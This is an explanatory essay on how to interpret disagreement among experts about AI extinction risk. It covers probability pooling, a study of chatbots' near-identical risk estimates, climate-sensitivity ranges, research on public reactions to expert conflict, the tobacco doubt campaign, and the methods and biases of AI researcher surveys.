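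If two experts both give a claim a 25% chance of being true, the right conclusion could be 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on where they started and whether they used the same evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, then each find evidence against the claim and move to 25%. If they found the same evidence, the answer is 25%. If they found independent evidence, each piece counts three to one against the claim, so together they count nine to one, and the probability falls to 10%. If both experts had instead started at 10% and independent evidence had moved each of them up to 25%, the same reasoning would give 50%.

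Many respondents can give similar answers without being independent of one another, as a study of AI models shows. In November 2026 Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, asked 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, the question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The models came from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 human researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

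Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, which would make their close agreement weaker evidence about the risk than the same agreement among 241 people who had examined it separately. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, including published polls of experts, and then adjust how they respond. In 18% of the answers, the model's explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The newer models' answers were also closer together than the older models' answers, possibly because the newer models had more training data in common.

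The median is the same as in the 2024 survey of researchers, but most of the models can't simply have copied it from there. Portfolio says that AI Impacts published the survey result in September 2026, and about half of the models came out before 5 March. The 10% may have come from earlier polls or from the many public figures who have given that number.

Simple repetition doesn't explain all of the study's results. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk mentions that more capable models may have better information about their own abilities, but says that the data don't show this. He also used only one wording of the question, in English. For now, someone who asks five chatbots about the risk and gets 10% from each should probably count their answers as one second-hand opinion.

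Human experts influence each other too, but their answers vary far more than the models' do. This suggests they aren't all repeating the same figure, though it doesn't show that any of them has good evidence.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate science shows that a field can know a great deal while its main estimate stays imprecise. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it for the US National Academy of Sciences at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same figures as its likely range in 2013, despite 34 more years of work and far better computers and satellites.

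Even when climate scientists couldn't agree within a factor of three during those 34 years, they knew that carbon dioxide traps heat, and that warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more. They also knew that much of their uncertainty came from clouds, which can cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight or warm it by trapping heat. Charney's group had looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and hadn't found one. Even the bottom of the range meant a significant change in the climate, so a government didn't need the exact figure to conclude that emissions mattered.

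In its sixth assessment, in 2021, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. It did this by combining several kinds of evidence, including the physics of clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. A mistake about how clouds form is unlikely to produce a matching mistake in an estimate based on the ice ages, so agreement between different kinds of evidence is much stronger support for a number than agreement between two researchers who use the same model.

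Climate scientists disagreed by a factor of three about a quantity whose causes they mostly understood, and they could test their ideas against past events. Among the middle half of the AI researchers, estimates differ by a factor of 25 for an event that has never happened. The climate case shows that a wide range of estimates doesn't prove ignorance, but it can't show that AI researchers know as much about their question as climate scientists did about theirs.

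### When the estimates cover almost everything

The other survey Hanania discusses, from 2022, is the hardest case for learning from differing estimates. He says the guesses ran from 0.1% to 100% and were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, meaning that about a third were between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third between 10% and 100%.

Such answers rule out very little. They look like guesses from someone who doesn't know even the right order of magnitude. Pooling them doesn't help much either. For a perfectly even spread, the median is about 3.2%, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.9%, and the mean is about 14.5%. The mean is now more than four times the median, so a single pooled figure mostly reflects the choice of method.

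The 2024 survey isn't much better evidence of agreement. An even spread would put 47% of the answers between 1% and 25%, and about half fell in that range. The main difference is that the answers were higher, with about half of the researchers saying 10% or more, compared with a third under an even spread. So the later survey is better evidence that researchers are worried than that they are converging on a number.

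*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* is a repost of the essay that advises governments not to rely on such numbers. It argues that if its authors announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence and give the number no weight without it. The authors think extinction is a special case because nobody can build a useful model of it. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and one of them advises a panel that makes forecasts about AI.

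Averaging a thousand guesses doesn't turn them into a measurement. If all anyone knew about the risk from AI were a list of estimates from 0.1% to 100%, they would know almost nothing about how large the risk is. They still shouldn't assume that it is zero, because the list doesn't support zero any more than it supports 50%. To learn more, they would have to look at the reasons researchers give for their numbers, and at whether those reasons come from different evidence.

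## Why do people take disagreement for ignorance?

Suppose two builders inspect a leaking roof. If both say repairs will cost between £2,000 and £6,000, the owner has a vague but consistent answer. If one says £2,000 and the other £6,000, she knows roughly as much about the cost, but she will probably think less of the builders.

Across three studies in *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999), people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed over two equally believable sources that conflicted, even though both pairs were equally informative. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. But when the outcome was bad, people split almost evenly between the two pairs, so the preference may be weak for questions about catastrophes.

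Some of this reaction is reasonable. Builders who give a range have admitted what they don't know. If two builders give precise figures that conflict, at least one of them is wrong and probably too confident. That is a reason to trust each of them a little less, but not to think the repair might cost £50.

People may also dislike conflicting information mainly when they can see an alternative. In an experiment described in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between lotteries. When they compared a small certain prize with a larger uncertain one, they treated conflicting information about the odds the same as a vague range. When they chose between two lotteries that differed only in whether the odds were conflicting or vague, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. News readers seldom get that direct choice, so they may mind conflict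 less than Smithson's participants did.

### Who or what people blame

How much a disagreement damages the experts' standing depends on whether people blame the experts or the difficulty of the subject.

For *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (2015), Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 342 Americans about 56 forecasts on subjects such as crime, health, terrorism and the economy. Each participant rated seven forecasts on how much the experts disagreed, how knowledgeable, competent, biased and open about uncertainty they were, and how complex and random the subject was. The researchers then looked at which ratings were correlated.

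Participants who did well on tests of reasoning and numeracy saw more disagreement on subjects they considered complex or random, or whose experts they thought were biased. Those who did worse saw more disagreement where they thought the experts were less competent. People who said they knew little about a subject also linked disagreement to incompetence, while those who said they knew more linked it to bias. Test scores had no significant relationship to how much people said they knew, so those who said they knew more weren't simply better at reasoning.

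The study can't show that disagreement made anyone think experts were incompetent, because someone who already thinks economists are incompetent may assume that they disagree a lot. Dieckmann and colleagues also describe earlier research that makes it harder to draw a simple conclusion. When a survey asked Americans why experts disagree about industrial hazards, 55% chose all three explanations offered: incompetence, self-interest and a lack of scientific knowledge. In Finnish interviews about food additives, more educated people favoured self-interest as an explanation, while less educated people blamed the difficulty of the science.

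Researchers as well as laypeople have made this inference. According to Dieckmann and colleagues, Einhorn argued in 1974 that consensus is necessary for expertise, so if supposed experts sharply disagree, we have reason to doubt that they are experts. But Shanteau argued in 2000 that we should expect competent people to disagree when they work on complex and changing problems.

### Disagreement compared with other kinds of uncertainty

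Scientists can express uncertainty without disagreeing. They can say that more research is needed, give a range or a probability, or point out that any scientific finding may later change. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) compared the effects of these statements with those of disagreement. Their review covered 48 publications, which reported 68 experiments with 38,947 participants.

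Most of the negative effects came from experiments about disagreement, and 17 of the publications reported at least one. Gustafson and Rice say that disagreement never had a positive effect, but their table lists an experiment on electromagnetic fields in which it improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. They say that ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none.

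But many of these "negative" effects are readers concluding that scientists are less certain. A reader who concludes this from an article about scientists disagreeing has understood the article, and is mistaken only if they then dismiss what the scientists do know.

Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined the results of 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and analyzed these outcomes separately. Disagreement made readers see a topic as more uncertain by 0.41 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen reader who had seen the disagreement would find the topic more uncertain than one who hadn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if disagreement had no effect. The effect on attitudes was much smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations, or about 53%. The effect on credibility was smaller still and could have been due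 to chance. Guo and colleagues also found that ranges and probabilities slightly worsened attitudes, contrary to the earlier review, but they had only three results on this.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies of scientific uncertainty in general and examined only its effect on trust. They found no overall effect, and 23 of the 28 studies had individually found none. Most of the studies used invented situations with no real communicators, so they may be weak evidence about people who have watched real experts argue for years.

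The effect of disagreement also varies with the subject and the reader. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) reports an experiment with 2,247 Americans in which disagreement did some harm when the subject was climate change, but none when it was food labelling or dangerous machinery. In another experiment in the 2020 review, reports of scientific disagreement about vaccine safety made opponents of vaccines more opposed and supporters more supportive.

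On this evidence, most people notice when experts disagree but don't automatically conclude that nobody knows. Some use the disagreement to support what they already believed. None of these experiments asked about the risk from AI, on which many people may not already have a firm opinion.

### How coverage hides agreement

People can also misjudge how much experts disagree. Reporters often quote one expert from each side, which critics call false balance when nearly all the experts agree. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether this practice misleads readers even when they can see exactly how many experts hold each view.

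In Koehler's first set of experiments, participants estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review. Some participants also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review. These participants distinguished slightly less between films that the critics agreed were good and films that divided them. In one version, they gave the good films an average of 88, compared with 90 from people who saw only the counts. But in another version, when Koehler asked how much the critics agreed in general, people who had read the excerpts perceived much less agreement.

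The next experiment used real votes by a panel of economists from leading American universities. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements and the percentage of economists on each side:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
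| Automation is a central reason why American median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

About half of the participants also read comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. On the first two statements, these participants perceived considerably less agreement than those who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the other two statements.

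Participants knew that Koehler had picked one comment from each side, so they had no reason to treat the pair as typical. But people often fail to allow for how someone chose an example. In an older experiment that Koehler describes, participants watched an interview with a prison guard who they knew had been picked for his unusual cruelty, and they still drew conclusions about prison guards in general. Seeing one person on each side might also make people think of an even split, or the conflict might make them feel unsure. Koehler's experiments don't show which explanation is right.

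The dissenting comments were also milder than the word "disagree" suggests. The economist who voted against the taxi statement wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." The one who voted against the carbon tax statement thought a sufficient tax wasn't feasible worldwide, which could be true even if a tax is the cheaper method.

Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a study in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change. This is compatible with Koehler's results, because information about the consensus could reduce the distortion without removing it.

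Economists agree with each other more than their reputation for disagreement suggests. Koehler's four statements can't show whether that reputation is fair, because he deliberately chose two with high agreement and two with low agreement. In *Views among Economists* (2013), Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl looked at the same panel's answers more broadly. They found wide agreement, especially on questions that economists had already researched heavily, and no sign of separate liberal and conservative camps. Economists at elite universities, like those on the panel, may agree with each other more than the whole profession does. But the public probably also hears more about questions that divide economists, such as the minimum wage, than about those they agree on, such as taxi fares.

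Something similar can happen with AI. When an article quotes Hinton's 10% and Huang's 0%, readers can't tell from those figures how many researchers are near either one. But quoting both men isn't necessarily false balance, which occurs only when nearly everyone in a field is on one side of the question.

### The tobacco campaign

Some companies have encouraged people to take disagreement for ignorance because they profited from the mistake. In the early 1950s, several studies linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies responded in January 1954 with a newspaper advertisement called *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*. It claimed that there was "no agreement among the authorities" about the cause of lung cancer and no proof that smoking was one of the causes.

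Some of the disagreement was real. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, suggested that a genetic trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. He was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but his objection was serious. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues answered it by pointing out that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain all of that difference, a hidden trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a trait. In 1964, the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

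Cigarette companies kept insisting that the harm from smoking was an open question. In a 1969 internal memo, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product," because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell this story in *Merchants of Doubt* and argue that some of the same people later used similar methods against climate science.

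The tobacco companies only needed smokers to believe that scientists hadn't settled whether cigarettes were safe, and that it was reasonable to keep smoking until they did. The second belief was a mistake even in 1954, because a smoker who thought there was only a one in three chance that cigarettes caused cancer had an excellent reason to quit.

### When distrust is earned

The tobacco case doesn't mean that experts should hide their disagreements. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), some experts think that scientists and officials too often overstated their confidence and withheld uncertainties during the Covid pandemic, and that the public lost trust when the evidence changed. It is sensible to trust an authority less after learning that it claimed more certainty than it had.

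Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested a case like this in *When evidence changes*. Their 800 participants read an invented announcement by a health authority that a new Covid vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. The authority admitted uncertainty in all but one version of the announcement. When the finding later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty.

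Admitting uncertainty may still reduce trust at the time. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected the loss to be greatest among people whose beliefs already matched the evidence, and according to their title, the effect does depend on that match. An official trying to reassure people who already agree with her therefore has a reason to leave the uncertainty out, even though she may regret it later.

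Presenting a real consensus can also backfire. In one experiment in Gustafson and Rice's review, researchers told participants that various percentages of experts, such as 60%, 80% or 98%, agreed about an environmental policy. Higher percentages increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't. Gustafson and Rice suggest that near-unanimity may have confirmed the second group's suspicion of collusion. If an authority exaggerates a consensus and people find out, they have better grounds for that suspicion.

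It takes evidence to justify comparing people who dismiss the risk of AI to the tobacco companies, as people who worry about AI sometimes do. Brown & Williamson's memo is damning because it shows the company setting out to make the public doubt facts. A chip company's profits are a reason to be careful with its chief executive's forecasts, but they don't show that he is insincere. Many researchers who doubt the danger also give reasons that others can examine, as Xing did about engineered viruses. The available data differ too. By 1969, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers for years and counted the deaths, whereas nobody has comparable data about AI systems more capable than people.

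The same standard applies to the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to keep out competitors. Coxon claims that executives sound calmer in public than in private, which would suggest that companies understate the danger. If internal documents confirmed that claim, the parallel with the tobacco case would be much closer than any that critics can draw from disagreement alone.

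## Which AI experts have been surveyed, and how far can the answers be trusted?

When newspapers say that AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10%, they usually mean the 1,489 people who answered a question from AI Impacts in December 2024. These people are a small part of the field, and how much we can conclude about other researchers from their answers depends on how AI Impacts found them, who ignored the invitation, and exactly what it asked.

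### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. It calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 survey was larger. It did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, so the respondents had not seen the AI models that companies released in the 21 months before publication.

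AI Impacts chooses people by where they publish. For the 2024 survey, it emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal), according to Portfolio. It received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. After removing responses from people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580.

Grace explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly discusses the 2023 survey but says the others are very similar. AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. The 2023 invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts showed each person a random selection of the questions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Some critics noticed how few people had answered a particular question and mistakenly thought the rest had skipped it.

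The extinction question had three versions. One was general, one covered only cases in which people can't control advanced AI, and one covered only the next 100 years. Almost every respondent answered one of them.

Choosing people by publication is transparent and hard to rig, but it misses experts who don't publish. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably has too few researchers from the companies that build frontier models, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. This could bias the results in either direction, since these researchers may be more alarmed by what they see or more attached to what they are building.

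Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has filmed interviews with 22 such people to make their views public. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that it had released 12 of the interviews, with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show why particular people are worried, but not what share of laboratory staff agree with them.

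### The other surveys

For a larger University College London (UCL) survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. These included scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team asked about researchers' attitudes and deliberately didn't ask for forecasts.

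Field's survey of why experts disagree about catastrophic risk was much smaller, with 111 participants.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a group that included researchers at Princeton, Cambridge and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as several people who listed themselves as independent. It used the Delphi method, in which experts first answer separately. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons people gave, and ask them to answer again. This lets experts learn from each other without a meeting in which the most senior or the loudest person dominates. Their answers usually end up closer together, but the final answers are no longer independent, and it can be hard to tell whether people changed their minds because they heard a good argument or because they didn't want to be the odd one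 out.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people who run or guide work on AI safety. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, roughly the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members new questions every month. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the members are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with a good forecasting record. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

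Some polls about AI survey experts in other fields. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts which countries and companies will have the most advanced AI in 2035 and who will govern it.

The news site Cybernews ran the most recent poll, which is also one of the smallest. It questioned authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

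| Survey | Who answered | Number | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 1,580 | Dates, risks and policy |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers in an online archive | 4,260 | Worries, benefits and responsibility |
| Field, published 2025 | AI experts | 111 | Why experts disagree about the risk |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published 2026 | Experts from several countries | 272 | Which AI risks matter most |
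| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, February 2026 | Leaders in AI safety | 59 | Existential risk and the arrival of AGI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, monthly | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, forecasters | A standing panel | Forecasts about AI and its effects |
| CFR | Foreign policy experts | 350 | Control of AI in 2035 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Authors of AI papers | 103 | AGI, risks and the pace of development |

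### Who answers and who doesn't

A small survey can be wrong by chance. Cybernews found that nearly 40% of its respondents wanted companies to slow down in developing the most advanced AI. Even if it had picked its 103 people at random, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 49%. The 3.9% who thought AGI was impossible were four people. Chance matters much less for AI Impacts, because the margin of error for 1,489 randomly sampled answers would be only about 2.5 percentage points either way.

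A large sample doesn't help if the people who answer differ from those who don't. In the AI Impacts survey, the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more were about 760 people, or less than 4% of the addresses AI Impacts emailed. Applying their answers to other researchers requires assuming that the people who ignored the email think roughly like those who answered it.

Some readers doubt this. When the 2023 results came out, a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar case. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them came from the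 perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

Grace accepts that a few people refuse for reasons like Dietterich's, but thinks they are too few to matter. Most people who delete a vague email about AI progress don't know that it leads to a question about extinction, and in 2023 only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Suppose the same share left in 2024, and all of them would have put the risk at zero. For every 100 people who opened the survey, there would be 15 zeros and 85 real answers, so the median would be around the 35th lowest of the 85. Even under this extreme assumption, the median would be below 10% but not below 1%, because only a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less, so there would still be reason to worry.

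Grace says AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part in the survey. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. She also found that respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

This is a convincing reply to the idea that activists produced the result. It also shows that some of the answers are weak evidence about AI, since the "very little" group included people who couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject. The 5% figure may partly reflect what people say when asked for the probability of a disaster they have never considered and can't rule out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher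 figures.

Women responded to the 2023 survey at about two thirds of the average rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so the two biases partly cancel out. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so Grace's checks, which mostly use the 2023 data, are somewhat less reassuring about the 2024 survey.

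Critics also say that AI Impacts might adjust its survey to please funders who are worried about AI. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes on paying respondents, which reduces the bias that critics complain about. Her answer is reasonable, though outsiders can't verify anyone's motives. AI Impacts has also published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code, which is a better safeguard because other people can look for mistakes.

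Selection bias is a much bigger problem with the safety leaders. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to pursue a career in AI safety. People who worry mainly about the harm AI does today often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". A survey like this can still show where people who share a concern disagree, for instance about which dangers are most urgent, but quoting their average estimate of the risk as what "AI experts" think would be misleading.

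The whole field could have a milder form of the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. People rarely spend years on a technology they expect to fail. These researchers don't necessarily underestimate the danger, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may find that prospect both exciting and frightening.

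### Two questions, 56 years apart

AI Impacts asks about full automation in two ways. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence, and when it will be possible to automate every occupation. In the 2024 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098.

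These answers are very hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, making cuts, talking to patients and deciding what to do when something goes wrong. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do all of the surgeon's tasks and everyone else's. So the date for all jobs should not be much later than the date for all tasks.

AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from different kinds of researcher answering each question. The gap also appeared in 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues got 2047 and 2116 from the same pair of questions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to Portfolio, the team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and wording may contribute.

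Perhaps "every task" is so abstract that people answer it by thinking about how fast AI is improving, while "every occupation" makes them think of a plumber in a cramped basement. People who picture a real job may also start to think about when employers would replace the worker. AI Impacts told respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption" in its question on machine intelligence, but that is easy to forget. If this explanation is right, the survey can't show whether the occupation question reminds people of real obstacles that they overlook in the task question or distracts them with irrelevant ones.

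AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both 2023 questions and gets a median of 2073. Quoting this date is more honest than quoting only the earlier or the later one, but it is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers.

In the 2023 survey, answers about extinction changed less with the wording. The three versions of the question all had medians of 5% or 10%. But a change of format mattered much more in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses in the AI Impacts FAQ. The researchers gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". These people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way.

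Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once. She also argues that someone who meant 0.0001%, but felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That seems right, but many people may still have no definite probability in mind until they are asked, and then make one up that fits the format. The lightning experiment would be worth repeating with AI researchers, who are used to working with very small numbers.

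A question's wording can also make the answers hard to interpret. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. A reader objected that the report had probably misstated what the answers meant. The scenario also bundles several achievements together, so it isn't clear how someone should answer if she expects AI to beat every software engineer by 2030 but not to write a good novel.

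### Why only 3% named existential risk

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. The UCL team presents this as a correction to the attention the subject gets. Karanam goes further, saying in the title of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their survey "suggests not".

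The question can't support that conclusion, because people could name only one main worry. Few homeowners would name fire as their main worry about their house, but most of them have fire insurance.

The 3.4% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. There were 51 categories, and even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate from existential risk, although the AI Impacts question counts a permanent and severe loss of human power together with extinction. Since one answer could go into up to three categories, these three together cover between 4% and 8.4% of the answers, and some of those answers were about problems milder than a catastrophe. The share of researchers whose main worry was the kind of outcome the AI Impacts question describes is therefore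 small however it is counted, but it may be higher than 3.4%.

The best evidence that the two surveys are compatible comes from AI Impacts' own respondents. According to Portfolio, 83% of them thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. They too were more worried about misinformation than about losing control of AI, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was still 10%. A person can worry about both deepfakes, which they believe are certain to do harm, and extinction, which they believe is unlikely.

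The answers to the UCL survey's open question do show that few AI researchers raise extinction as their main concern when nobody brings it up. A closed question about extinction can't show this, because it brings the subject up itself. The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, though a reader who had seen only the 10% figure might think they were.

Each team criticises the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for probabilities hides the variety and uncertainty of researchers' views. Grace says that O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of only 4%, while O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%. Both are correct, because the higher figure counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire and the lower one counts only the 4,260 included in the analysis. In 2024, AI Impacts analysed answers from about 8% of the people it invited.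 Most of the researchers each survey was aimed at did not take part, and O'Donovan's team says that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to answer.

### Opinion and truth

A good survey can show how opinion is distributed in a group if the group is well defined and the people who answer are typical of it. The AI Impacts survey does this reasonably well for people who publish at the main AI conferences. It is strong evidence that worry about extinction isn't confined to a few activists, and Grace defends the survey mainly on those grounds. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it had been true.

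A better sample would show more accurately what researchers believe, but not whether they are right. If someone had surveyed every physicist in the world in the autumn of 1933, most would probably have sided with Rutherford about atomic power, and their answers would have been a poor guide to the next twelve years.

Forecasts can be checked when the dates are close enough. LEAP's members have estimated, for example, the chance that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. With enough questions like this, the Forecasting Research Institute can find out which members tend to be right and whether the AI scientists do better than the economists. A good record would be a reason to take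 someone's views on AI more seriously, though predicting progress in mathematics is a different skill from predicting whether people will keep control of AI.

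## Do experts agree that AI is advancing fast and that alignment is unsolved?

Besides using surveys, we can look for agreement by asking people from opposite camps what they all accept. Two widely read accounts of the future of AI came out in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors, described how AI systems might automate AI research and then rapidly transform the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

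Three months later, members of both teams went to a two-day workshop and tried to find something about the near future that they strongly disagreed on. To their surprise, they failed. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint text, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, list eleven points that they all accept:

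1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will spread gradually, and people will mostly use it as a tool.
2. If strong AGI arrives within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all.
3. AI systems will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI) within a few years.
4. In 2029 they may still fail at errands such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived by then.
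5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems.
7. Current AI systems should not control critical systems or make important decisions on their own.
8. Developers should be open about their safety measures, and independent auditors should check them.
9. Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
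11. Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The two teams still disagree about the long run. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, and their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. Six people are too few to show how common these opinions are, and people who agree to write together may be more conciliatory than their colleagues. But the six were looking for disagreements, so the points they agree on are a good place to start. The third and sixth points matter most to the wider dispute about risk.

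### Rising scores

Hardly any expert denies that AI systems have improved quickly at many tasks, or that they will probably keep improving for at least a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most experts expect further improvement. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The contributors include Hinton, Kapoor and Narayanan, as well as Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

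The report also calls AI capabilities "jagged", because the same system can answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and scores have risen a lot since then.

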